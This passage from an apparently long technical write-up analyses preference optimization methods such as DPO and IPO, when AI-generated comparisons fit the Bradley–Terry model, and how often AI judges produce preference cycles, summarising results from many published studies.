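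In theory, RLHF has the same optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it is more robust in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its fitted gaps finite and lets the KL penalty still constrain the policy. DPO loses that protection by skipping the reward model. This argument applies especially to synthetic comparisons, because the pipeline already had a reward model with finite scores and discarded them when it converted them to hard labels. In the running example, a gap of 3 between A and C corresponds to a win probability of 0.95, which the hard label replaces with 1.

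Developers usually stop training long before the policy collapses, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept early stopping as a form of regularization. But then the stopping time limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, which in theory is the role of $\beta$. Overfitting can also occur when reward gaps are finite. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) assumes bounded rewards and labels drawn from a Bradley–Terry model, and shows that the KL penalty is still too weak to prevent overfitting when the data cover the possible responses poorly.

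### IPO and the average win rate

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed an alternative called IPO (Identity Preference Optimization). They start from a family of objectives,

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\text{ beats }y')\big)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that generated the responses for comparison, $\tau$ plays the part of $\beta$, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. If $\Psi$ converts a probability into log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the optimum is the same as for RLHF and DPO. IPO leaves the probability as it is. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a certain win has a finite value and the KL penalty keeps its force. The optimum is

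$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(P(y\text{ beats }\mu)/\tau\big),$$

where $P(y\text{ beats }\mu)$ is the average win rate of $y$ against responses drawn from $\mu$.

In the simplest example, one response always beats the other, and both the reference and sampling policies are uniform. If a comparison of a response with itself counts as half a win, the win rates are 3/4 and 1/4. The better response gets a probability of 0.62 at $\tau=1$ and 0.993 at $\tau=0.1$, whereas DPO's optimum gives it a probability of 1 at any $\tau$.

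The win rates of A, B and C are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6 for every row of the table of scores, and they are equally spaced. At $\tau=1/3$ the optimal probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering $\tau$ moves probability towards A, and raising it moves all three probabilities back towards the reference policy, but the two log-ratio gaps stay equal. No value of $\tau$ reproduces the optimal policy for any of the three rows.

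When the higher score always wins, a response's average win rate is its percentile among the responses the sampling policy generates. The gaps between win rates therefore depend on how often the policy generates each response. If it generated A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their win rates would be 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the gap between A and B would be more than twice the gap between B and C. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, describe an online version in which the opponents come from the policy being trained. The win rates then shift as the policy changes, but the sizes of the score differences still don't affect them.

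IPO doesn't need to compute win rates in order to train. Its loss on a pair is

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2,$$

so every pair has the same target gap, $1/(2\tau)$. Fisch and colleagues point out that this amounts to regression on a reward of 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one. In the running example the policy can't meet all three targets, because the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two. The least-squares compromise makes the two smaller gaps two thirds of the target and the larger one four thirds. Each smaller gap is then $1/(3\tau)$, as the formula for the optimum requires.

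That agreement holds when both responses in each pair are independent draws from $\mu$. Pipelines that keep only the best and worst of several candidates violate this condition. If each response appears in only one pair and the policy is flexible enough, IPO will give every kept pair a gap of exactly $1/(2\tau)$, whether the proxy scored the two responses 0.2 apart or 20 apart. IPO prevents the divergence by imposing a default scale, which may not resemble the one the pipeline discarded.

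DPO and IPO also constrain the policy less than you would expect from the KL term in the objective. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, observe that multiplying the probabilities of both responses by the same factor changes neither loss. Both losses constrain the ratio between the two probabilities, but each probability can still move far from its reference value. The pairs nearly always cover few of the possible responses, so many policies fit the data equally well, including some far from the reference policy.

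### How many bits a pair contains

Information theory gives a rough measure of how much of the order survives. Learning which of $N$ equally likely possibilities is true provides $\log_2 N$ bits. Five responses without ties can be ordered in 120 ways, so knowing their full order provides 6.9 bits. (Five ratings on a ten-point scale could provide as many as 16.6.) There are 20 ways to pick a best and a worst response, so knowing both provides 4.3 bits and leaves six possible orders for the other three.

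Identifying the best and worst of five responses provides 4.3 bits of information, but DPO's loss uses at most one bit, because it depends only on the two texts and which one won. The other 3.3 bits identify which of the ten possible pairs contains the best and worst responses, and they are useless without the three missing responses. Training on all ten pairs would provide the full 6.9 bits in the ranking. The total is less than ten bits because A over B and B over C already imply A over C.

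A label carries one bit of information only if the winner was unpredictable. If the longer answer wins 90% of the time, a label gives about 0.47 bits to someone who knows the two lengths. *CantoneseLLM v2* is an extreme case because its filter keeps a pair only when the chosen answer is longer. Its labels therefore add no information once the lengths are known, and a policy could rank every pair correctly just by making longer answers more likely. The information that the composite scores added to that dataset is in the selection of pairs, not in the labels.

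These counts measure how much a label reveals about the ranking for one prompt, not how useful a dataset is. At one bit per prompt, the labels for UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts would fit in 8 kilobytes. Training on them is still effective because the texts show which differences the labels refer to.

### Whether the order reaches the policy

DPO orders responses by the ratio of trained to reference probability, and this order can be correct even when the order of the probabilities themselves is wrong. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. With scores of 3, 2 and 0 and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives them 0.11, 0.38 and 0.51. A is now about eleven times as likely as before and B about four times, while C has lost almost half its probability. The ratios are in the right order, but the policy still writes C most often and A least often. This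 is intended, because the KL penalty is meant to give weight to what the reference policy already does.

Wills and colleagues use the term contextual preference accuracy for the share of comparisons in which the preferred response gained probability relative to the other one. When the higher score always wins, a low DPO loss guarantees that this share is high. A pair whose ratios are in the wrong order adds at least $\log 2$, or about 0.69, to the total loss, so with an average loss of 0.07, at most about one pair in ten is wrong. Wills and colleagues prove a looser bound that also covers noisy labels.

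A stricter test is whether the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called the share of pairs that pass this test the ranking accuracy, and found it was below 60% for most of the tuned models of the time. On one validation set, four 7-billion-parameter models, including Zephyr and Llama 2 Chat, scored between 40% and 42%, worse than guessing. Length was part of the reason, because longer texts tend to have lower probabilities and people often prefer longer answers. Dividing each log-probability by the response's length raised the scores to 53% or 54%.

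Chen and colleagues also used the recorded proportions of raters who preferred each response to calculate how accurate each model would be if training had reached the exact optimum. Over a range of values of $\beta$, the median accuracy was at least 93% for all four models before any adjustment for length. They attribute the models' lower actual accuracy to wrong rankings in the reference policy, which DPO seldom corrects. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on human preferences and followed individual pairs. When the validation loss was at its lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in the loss came from wider gaps in pairs that were already ranked correctly.

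A formula in the same paper shows why corrections are rare. Let $c$ be the log of the ratio of the rejected response's reference probability to the chosen one's. The trained policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on that pair falls to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $c=10$, the loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.31. With $c=50$, which could arise if the chosen answer were 50 tokens longer and each token lowered the log-probability by 1, it must fall to 0.0067. By then the pair's weight in the gradient has also dropped from 0.5 to 0.0067, so the pair has almost no further effect on training.

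Deng and colleagues report newer figures for DPO versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Ranking accuracy was between 65% and 82% on test pairs from UltraFeedback, which also supplied the training prompts, but averaged only 53% to 56% on RM-Bench, a harder test of subtle distinctions. On RM-Bench, the models ranked about 90% of pairs correctly when the better answer also had the better style, but only 13% to 19% when it had the worse style. The probabilities evidently followed style much more than content. Deng and colleagues attribute the errors to DPO, which they say puts too much of its gradient on pairs that are already ranked correctly. Their own method, which shifts effort to the wrongly ranked pairs, raised the averages by two to four points, but accuracy on the pairs with misleading style never exceeded about 25%, so most of the shortfall must have some other cause.

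Higher ranking accuracy isn't necessarily better, however. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the trained model's answers with a baseline's. Early in training, ranking accuracy and the win rate against the baseline rose together. Once the model had moved far from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. They suggest that widening the gaps eventually damages the general writing ability the model acquired in pretraining.

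A policy can also get the order of a pair right while making both responses less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. IPO produced similar results. In a larger experiment, they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Pairs whose two responses had similar internal representations caused the drop, and removing them largely prevented it. Proxy scores don't directly identify such pairs, because two responses can have very different scores and still have similar representations in the model being trained.

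## When AI-made comparisons fit the Bradley–Terry model

Estimating score gaps from verdicts makes sense only if one score per response can reproduce the win probabilities. Some preferences can't be represented this way, no matter how many verdicts are collected or how large the model is. Whether such preferences arise depends largely on how a pipeline makes its pairs.

### The condition on every three responses

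Write $f(A,B)$ for the log-odds that A beats B. Under Bradley–Terry this equals $r(A)-r(B)$, so the scores cancel around any three responses:

$$f(A,B)+f(B,C)+f(C,A)=0.$$

Wills and colleagues also prove the converse, that suitable scores exist if the sum is zero for every three responses to a prompt. One choice is to give each response $y$ the score $f(y,y_0)$, where $y_0$ is any fixed response. The condition applied to $y$, $y'$ and $y_0$ makes $f(y,y')$ equal to the difference between the scores of $y$ and $y'$.

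Comparisons can rank responses in a consistent order and still not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.7, which is log-odds of 0.847. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of A over C must equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. That sum is 1.694, so A should beat C with probability 0.84, not 0.7. Equivalently, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A should sum to zero, but here they sum to 0.847.

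These preferences even satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, a property that Fang and colleagues describe for Bradley–Terry and related models. It means that if A has at least an even chance of beating B, and B has at least an even chance of beating C, then A's chance of beating C is at least as high as either of those chances. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) lists it as the strictest of three conditions on order. Bradley–Terry is stricter still, because five responses have ten pairwise win probabilities and the model has only four independent score gaps to match them.

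A small departure from the Bradley–Terry model may mean little. Suppose a judge prefers A to B with probability 0.7, and B to C with probability 0.7. Bradley–Terry then implies a probability of 0.845 that the judge prefers A to C, while Thurstone's model, which assumes normal noise, implies 0.853. A judge with normal noise would therefore differ from Bradley–Terry by only 0.06 in log-odds.

### Triangle-curl and the cost of misfit

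To measure how badly preferences break the condition, Wills and colleagues define the triangle-curl,

$$\mathcal I=\mathbb E\Big[\big(f(y_1,y_2)+f(y_2,y_3)+f(y_3,y_1)\big)^2\Big],$$

where the average runs over prompts and over three responses drawn independently from one distribution. It is zero exactly when Bradley–Terry holds.

They then bound the excess loss, which is the lowest logistic loss achievable with any scores minus the lowest achievable by an unrestricted predictor of pairs. If the model can represent any scores, the excess loss is at most $\mathcal I/24$. If all the true and predicted probabilities also lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the excess loss is at least $\delta^2\mathcal I/6$. A larger network can remove error from limited capacity, but under those conditions it cannot reduce the excess loss below this lower bound.

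In the example with three probabilities of 0.7, if the responses are drawn uniformly from A, B and C, the triangle-curl is 0.16. This is because the three draws are all different only two times in nine, and the sum is zero otherwise. The upper bound on the excess loss is then 0.0066, and the lower bound, with $\delta=0.24$, is 0.0015. The actual excess is 0.0056, on top of an unavoidable loss of 0.64, so it would hardly be visible on a training curve. The best-fitting scores rank the responses correctly, but they predict 0.64 for the two adjacent pairs and 0.76 for A over C, so every win probability is off by about six points.

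Splitting the log-odds into two parts shows where the error comes from. Wills and colleagues prove that score differences fit the log-odds with the least squared error when each response's score is its average log-odds against a random opponent. Here those scores are 0.56, 0 and −0.56. The remainder is circular, with 0.28 in favour of A over B, B over C, and C over A. So preferences with a consistent order can still contain a circular component that no scores can express.

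Wills and colleagues leave a practical estimator of triangle-curl to future work. One difficulty is sampling noise. If a judge fits the model exactly, with win probabilities of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.84, noise alone produces an average squared sum of about 0.17 when each pair is measured with 100 verdicts. The true squared sum for the judge with three probabilities of 0.7 is 0.72. With ten verdicts per pair, the average squared sum from noise would be much larger than that.

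The theory also makes assumptions that synthetic data often violate. It assumes that neither response in a pair is certain to be preferred, that the order of presentation does not affect the verdict, and that the two responses are drawn independently from the same distribution. Pairing the best and worst of five candidates violates the last assumption.

### Labels from reward models and AI judges

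If a developer scores two responses, A and B, with a reward model $r$ and samples the label so that A wins with probability $\sigma(r(A)-r(B))$, the labels fit Bradley–Terry by construction, even if the reward model is useless. A good fit shows only that the labels are consistent with some set of scores, which may not measure anything useful.

Filtering such data is harmless if the rule depends only on the two responses. For example, dropping every pair with a gap below 1 leaves the win probabilities of the other pairs unchanged. A filter that depends on which response won changes these probabilities. *FinTrace* keeps only the comparisons that the reference solution wins, so the reference solution's win probability becomes 1 in the filtered data wherever it was above zero.

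Most pipelines instead label the higher-scoring response as preferred. The log-odds are then infinite and their sum around three responses is undefined, so the theorem does not apply. These labels are consistent with a single ranking, but no finite scores reproduce them exactly. A Bradley–Terry model can approximate them as closely as desired if all the scores are multiplied by a large enough constant.

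A developer has to measure whether comparisons from an AI judge sampled at a nonzero temperature fit the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the judge answers immediately with one of two verdict tokens, whose logits are $z_A$ and $z_B$. At temperature $T$, the log-odds for A are $(z_A-z_B)/T$. The comparisons fit only if $z_A-z_B$ is the difference between two separate scores, one for each text. It need not be, because the judge reads both texts together, and some judges even produce cycles. Changing the temperature doesn't affect whether the comparisons fit. Halving it doubles every log-odds and quadruples the triangle-curl, so a curl of zero stays zero and any other curl remains. If the judge reasons before its verdict, the win probability is an average over many possible chains of reasoning, and changing the temperature no longer simply rescales the log-odds.

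The Bradley–Terry model requires that A's chance of beating B not depend on where A appears in the prompt. Position bias, a tendency to favour whichever response comes first (or second), violates this basic requirement. *Who can we trust?* (2026) therefore corrects for position bias before fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the probabilities that AI judges give.

Randomizing the order of the responses is a common precaution, but it restores only the basic requirement. Suppose a judge's log-odds equal the score gap plus 1 for whichever response comes first. With gaps of 1, 2 and 3, the win probabilities averaged over both orders have log-odds of 0.80, 1.67 and 2.61. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 2.47. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities would cancel this particular bias exactly.

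### A strong model's response over a weak model's

Pipelines can also label pairs without judging the texts. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model write every chosen response and the 1.5-billion-parameter version write every rejected one. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3 across eleven benchmarks, although Tülu 3's pairs relied on GPT-4o's ratings and on much larger models. *Olmo 3* uses the same approach for part of its data.

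A theorem by Pukdee and colleagues covers this design. Suppose that, for each prompt, the chosen response comes from a distribution $p_+$ and the rejected one, independently, from $p_-$. If the same two texts turn up together, $y$ is the chosen one with probability

$$\frac{p_+(y)\,p_-(y')}{p_+(y)\,p_-(y')+p_+(y')\,p_-(y)}.$$

The log-odds are therefore a difference between two scores, each of the form

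$$r(y)=\log\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}.$$

When a strong model writes the preferred response and a weak model independently writes the rejected one, Bradley–Terry holds exactly. The learned score of a response is the log of the ratio between its probability under the strong model and its probability under the weak one. Conversely, for any preferences that fit Bradley–Terry, some pair of independent generators would produce them.

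That score does not necessarily measure quality. Suppose the strong and weak models each write an excellent answer with probability 0.3, so its score is zero. Suppose also that the strong model writes a mediocre answer with a summary table with probability 0.10, and the weak model with probability 0.01. The mediocre answer scores 2.3, and the fitted model gives it ten-to-one odds of being preferred to the excellent one.

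Putting this score into the formula for DPO's optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the reference policy is the weak model and $\beta=1$, the optimum is the strong model. At $\beta=0.1$, the ratio of the strong model's probability to the weak model's is raised to the tenth power, and the policy goes well past the strong model in every way the two models differ. This may help explain how a model can learn from pairs in which both responses are worse than its own.

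This kind of extrapolation has no built-in limit. Geng and colleagues trained a model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headers per answer. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headers was preferred to one with two, the average rose to 81.1. Using supervised fine-tuning instead, on only the three-header answers, lowered the average from 5.9 to 4.4.

The theorem assumes that each generator could have produced either text. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues used greedy decoding, so each model had only one possible response to each prompt. The ratio is then infinite or zero, as it is when the sign of a score gap determines the label.

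How closely the generator ratio tracks quality has to be measured. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a 3-billion-parameter model to write all the rejected reasoning traces and varied the model that wrote the chosen ones. An AI judge rated both on a 1–5 scale. The average gap in step coherence (whether each step follows from the last) was 0.96 when a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen traces and 2.08 when a 49-billion-parameter model did. The gaps in the other four rated qualities also widened. On average, then, a wider gap between generators brings a wider gap in judged quality.

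In another experiment in the same paper, Lee and colleagues trained on pairs of answers from a single model, using all four combinations of right and wrong for the chosen and rejected answers. Accuracy on mathematics rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when wrong answers were preferred to right ones. They conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. But if both answers are random correct answers from the same model, $p_+$ equals $p_-$ and every score is zero. Unless some other criterion determined which answer was marked chosen, some of the gain probably did not come from the labels.

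The responses in a pair can differ in length as well as quality. *Olmo 3* reports that larger models write longer responses, and it limits the length difference within a pair to 100 tokens in its chat and multi-turn data. If such a filter applies the same limit whichever response is preferred, it doesn't change the win probabilities of the remaining pairs. It removes the pairs with the largest length differences, but the score can still reward length.

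The benefits also vary. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that average benchmark results changed by less than 1%, and sometimes fell, after training on pairs in which the response from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was preferred to the one from the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

Pukdee and colleagues warn that the independence condition fails badly when someone makes the chosen response by editing the rejected one, since the chosen text then depends on the rejected text. This is a reason to test the fit, but it doesn't prove that the fit is poor. For example, labels drawn from a reward model's Bradley–Terry probabilities fit perfectly even though the winner and loser of each pair are not independent.

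### The closest Bradley–Terry model

Training produces scores even when no set of scores fits the preferences exactly. Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss finds the model whose win probabilities are closest to the true ones, measured by KL divergence and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. The weights don't matter if an exact fit exists and the model can represent it. Otherwise, they can determine which response ranks first.

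Suppose A beats B 55% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. The majority order is A, B, C, with no cycle. Here are the best fits for two ways of collecting the comparisons:

| Pair | True probability | Fit, all pairs equally common | Fit, A–B ten times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| B over C | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

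Both columns use the same preferences. When all pairs are compared equally often, the fit ranks B first, although A beats B. A ranks first once the A–B comparison is more than 3.5 times as common as each of the others.

When preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, more data makes the fit converge, but not to the true probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with two artificial sets of preferences that had the same best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores, although only one set followed the model. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the best-fitting scores in both cases, but the average error in the win probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the set that followed the model and 6.6 for the other.

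### Borda count and hidden criteria

In the equal-counts column, responses are ranked by average win probability, a method known in voting theory as the Borda count. This happens because the best fit makes each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. A's true and fitted probabilities against the other two responses both add up to 1.15, and B's both add up to 1.40. Raising a response's score raises its predicted chances against every opponent, so the response with more actual wins must have the higher score.

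Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses this way whenever pairs are sampled uniformly. They apply the result to hidden context, meaning anything that affects the verdicts but is not an input to the learned model, such as who judged a pair or by what criterion.

AI judging can easily create hidden context. Suppose one judge assesses accuracy and gives A, B and C scores of 2, 0 and 0, while another assesses clarity and gives them 2, 2 and 0. Each judge's verdicts follow Bradley–Terry exactly. If each judges half the comparisons of each pair, the pooled probabilities are 0.69 for A over B, 0.69 for B over C and 0.88 for A over C. Given the first two probabilities, Bradley–Terry would require 0.83 for A over C. Averaging the two judges' scores before making the comparisons would avoid the problem.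 In the mixed *Olmo 3* data, the rule behind each label is hidden context.

The Borda count can differ from the ranking by average benefit. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot can mention a grant for low-income students, who make up 20% of its users. If the information is worth 10 to each of them and −1 to everyone else, mentioning the grant has an average value of 1.2. But a response that mentions it loses 80% of comparisons with one that leaves it out, so the fit ranks it lower. The Borda count averages a response's percentile under each criterion, which gives little weight to extreme benefits or harms. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can also be a safeguard, since following whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

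The ranking learned from comparisons provably matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response, under a mild condition on that noise. Without such an assumption, no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit, however many comparisons it has.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a real mixture of criteria, the HH-RLHF dataset, in which some human raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each part and one on both, then gave the models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into harmful answers. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful response 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7% and the combined model 25.1%. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts, so the combined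 model is a compromise. The developer did not choose the balance between the two criteria, which depends on the comparisons in the dataset.

Real pipelines rarely draw pairs uniformly, and without uniform pairs a Bradley–Terry fit may not even preserve the Borda ranking. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that predicts what happens when a robot arm pushes a cube. Simulation gave the exact frequencies of the twelve possible outcomes. For each comparison, a simulated judge saw one real outcome and picked the closer of two candidates, which came mostly from the model's own predictions. In 107 of 153 test conditions, the best Bradley–Terry fit ranked the outcomes differently from the Borda count.

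The learned probabilities were a larger problem. An outcome that never happens can still be closer to the real one than its rival is, so it wins some comparisons and the fit gives it a positive probability. With 64 comparisons per condition, training raised the total probability of outcomes that never occurred in the simulation from 0.8% to about 40%, close to the 37.9% that Shi and colleagues had calculated in advance for the optimum. Raising the number of comparisons to 1,024 did not remove the shift. Uniform sampling didn't either, so the sampling changed the order but was not the main cause of the misplaced probability.

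Training on the same comparisons with a different loss, which used the judge's exact rule, left less than 1% on those outcomes. The comparisons therefore contained the information, but the Bradley–Terry loss did not recover it correctly. The experiment used one model, one task and one artificial judge, and its aim was to learn how often outcomes occur, which DPO pairs don't usually measure. Still, the Bradley–Terry loss here is the DPO loss with $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference policy, and its optimum depends only on the outcomes, the sampling and the judge.

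### When the policy is the obstacle

DPO can also fail to fit labels that follow Bradley–Terry perfectly, and so have zero triangle-curl, if the policy cannot produce the required implicit rewards. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* gives an example with three responses whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. At the starting point $\theta=0$, all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. Raising the probability of the first response relative to the third always lowers the probability of the second, which has the highest reward.

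If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO with $\beta=1$ raises $\theta$ to 1 to match the gap between their rewards. The best response's probability falls from 0.33 to 0.09, and the average reward drops to 0.85. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first two responses, $\theta$ goes to −0.5 and the average reward rises to 1.20. Both datasets contain unlimited, correctly sampled labels. RLHF with an accurate reward model could not end below the starting reward, because it can always stay at the reference policy, which incurs no KL penalty.

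This failure looks similar to a nonzero triangle-curl, since in both cases the result is a closest fit that depends on the pair counts. A more flexible policy can fix this failure but not a nonzero triangle-curl, because it cannot make inconsistent log-odds consistent.

This failure hardly matters in practice if a large model can fit every pair. Fisch and colleagues assume it can, but *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* argues otherwise, because possible prompts and responses vastly outnumber parameters. Its proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to each training response's implicit reward, under a constraint that steers the policy towards the RLHF solution. After AuxDPO training on UltraFeedback, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model answered 39.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, compared with 27.1% after ordinary DPO and 25.4% before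 either. This large gain does not establish that the model's limited flexibility caused DPO's lower score, because the extra numbers could also absorb labelling errors.

If labels are drawn from Bradley–Terry and the policy is flexible enough, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum for any reference policy that gives every response some probability. This holds even when the reference policy favours the worse response so strongly that the optimal policy still favours it, a case in which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods pursue different objectives.

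## Cycles in AI judgments

A Bradley–Terry fit can get the direction of a preference right even when it gets the size wrong. But when preferences form a cycle, no set of scores can get every direction right. Three responses form a cycle if A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each more than half the time. Longer cycles follow the same pattern.

Transitivity can also fail in milder ways. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.7 and B beats C with probability 0.8. Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time. The moderate form requires at least 0.7, the smaller of the two probabilities, and the strong form requires at least 0.8, the larger. The Bradley–Terry model implies a probability of 0.90. A cycle breaks even the weak condition. A judge that prefers A to C with probability 0.6 breaks the moderate and strong conditions without creating a cycle.

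### A cycle of three responses

Suppose an AI judge prefers response A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.8. Each response wins 80% of its comparisons with one rival and 20% with the other, an average of 50%. If a developer compares the three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even chance for every pair, no matter how many verdicts the developer collects.

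The fit has an average loss of log 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A predictor using the true probabilities would have a loss of 0.500 nats. If the two responses are independent uniform draws, a third of the pairs match a response with itself and add no excess loss, so the unavoidable excess averages 0.128 nats. The triangle-curl is 3.84, so the bounds of Wills and colleagues place this excess between 0.026 and 0.160 nats. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) derives a similar lower bound on the misfit of any scalar reward.

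The equal scores depend on equal counts. If the developer compares A and B eight times as often as the other pairs, the fit puts A 1.08 above B, with C halfway between. It then predicts that A beats C 63% of the time, when in fact C beats A 80% of the time. The table shows the fitted order for each choice of the frequent pair, and DPO's optimal policy with $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference policy:

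| Pair compared eight times as often | Fitted order | Probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| None | All equal | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| A and B | A, C, B | 0.52, 0.18, 0.30 |
| B and C | B, A, C | 0.30, 0.52, 0.18 |
| C and A | C, B, A | 0.18, 0.30, 0.52 |

The judge's preferences are the same in every row, so the ranking depends on the sampling plan. At $\beta=0.1$, the policy in the second row would write A more than 99% of the time. Picking the best response by knockout is just as arbitrary. If the judge compares A with B and then the winner with C, C wins 68% of the time, and whichever response enters last has the same advantage.

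Suppose a judge always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Unanimous labels usually push the gaps between fitted scores towards infinity, but here each response has a loss as well as a win, and the fitted scores are all equal. If the dataset has only one pair per prompt, it includes just one of these three comparisons, which can't be distinguished from a comparison that isn't part of a cycle.

Labels derived from ratings can form a cycle only if the ratings vary. Suppose an AI judge rates responses separately on a 1–9 scale and gives A a 2, 4 or 9, B a 1, 6 or 8, and C a 3, 5 or 7, all with equal chance. A then outscores B in five of the nine combinations, B outscores C in five, and C outscores A in five, although each has an average rating of 5. Comparing average ratings removes the cycle. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*,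 found that averages were also usually more accurate than the single most likely rating.

### How often AI judges cycle

A judge that guesses produces a cycle in 25% of triples. A judge that fits Bradley–Terry exactly also produces cycles if it samples one verdict per pair from its preference probabilities. With the gaps of 1, 2 and 3 from the running example, 6.1% of triples are cyclic. These cycles are split evenly between the two directions, which happens whenever the log-odds around the triangle sum to zero. With the 0.8 preferences above, 51% of triples form a cycle in one direction and 0.8% in the other.

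In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare answers from three models at a time on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions. They calculated win probabilities from the judge's token probabilities and averaged them over both orders of presentation. They first measured the share of instructions with non-transitive verdicts. Probabilities between 0.475 and 0.525 counted as ties, so this share includes patterns such as A tying with B and B tying with C while A beats C. Their second measure, soft deviation, is how far each observed win probability is from the one that the Bradley–Terry model implies from the other two pairs.

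| Judge | Models compared | Non-transitive, with ties | Non-transitive, without ties | Soft deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Far apart in quality | 3.98% | 0.25% | 0.112 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Close in quality | 8.45% | 2.86% | 0.143 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Far apart in quality | 21.37% | 1.12% | 0.265 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Close in quality | 20.87% | 1.99% | 0.263 |

Strict cycles are rare in all four rows, and most of the non-transitive cases involve a tie. For GPT-4-Turbo, both measures rise when the models are similar, but for GPT-3.5-Turbo neither shows this pattern. Swapping the order of the answers flipped at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences on more than 96% of instructions, and averaging the two orders turned many of those preferences into ties. Position bias also affects soft deviation directly, because the formula averages the divergences over presentations instead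 of averaging the probabilities first.

Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before judging made it less sensitive to order but more prone to cycles. On the close models, the number of instructions with no flipped preference rose from 217 to 301, while strict cycles rose from 23 to 47. A checklist of evaluation questions made little difference.

Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models once they averaged each pair's win probabilities over all instructions. That is reassuring for a leaderboard, but preference optimization learns from comparisons of responses to individual prompts.

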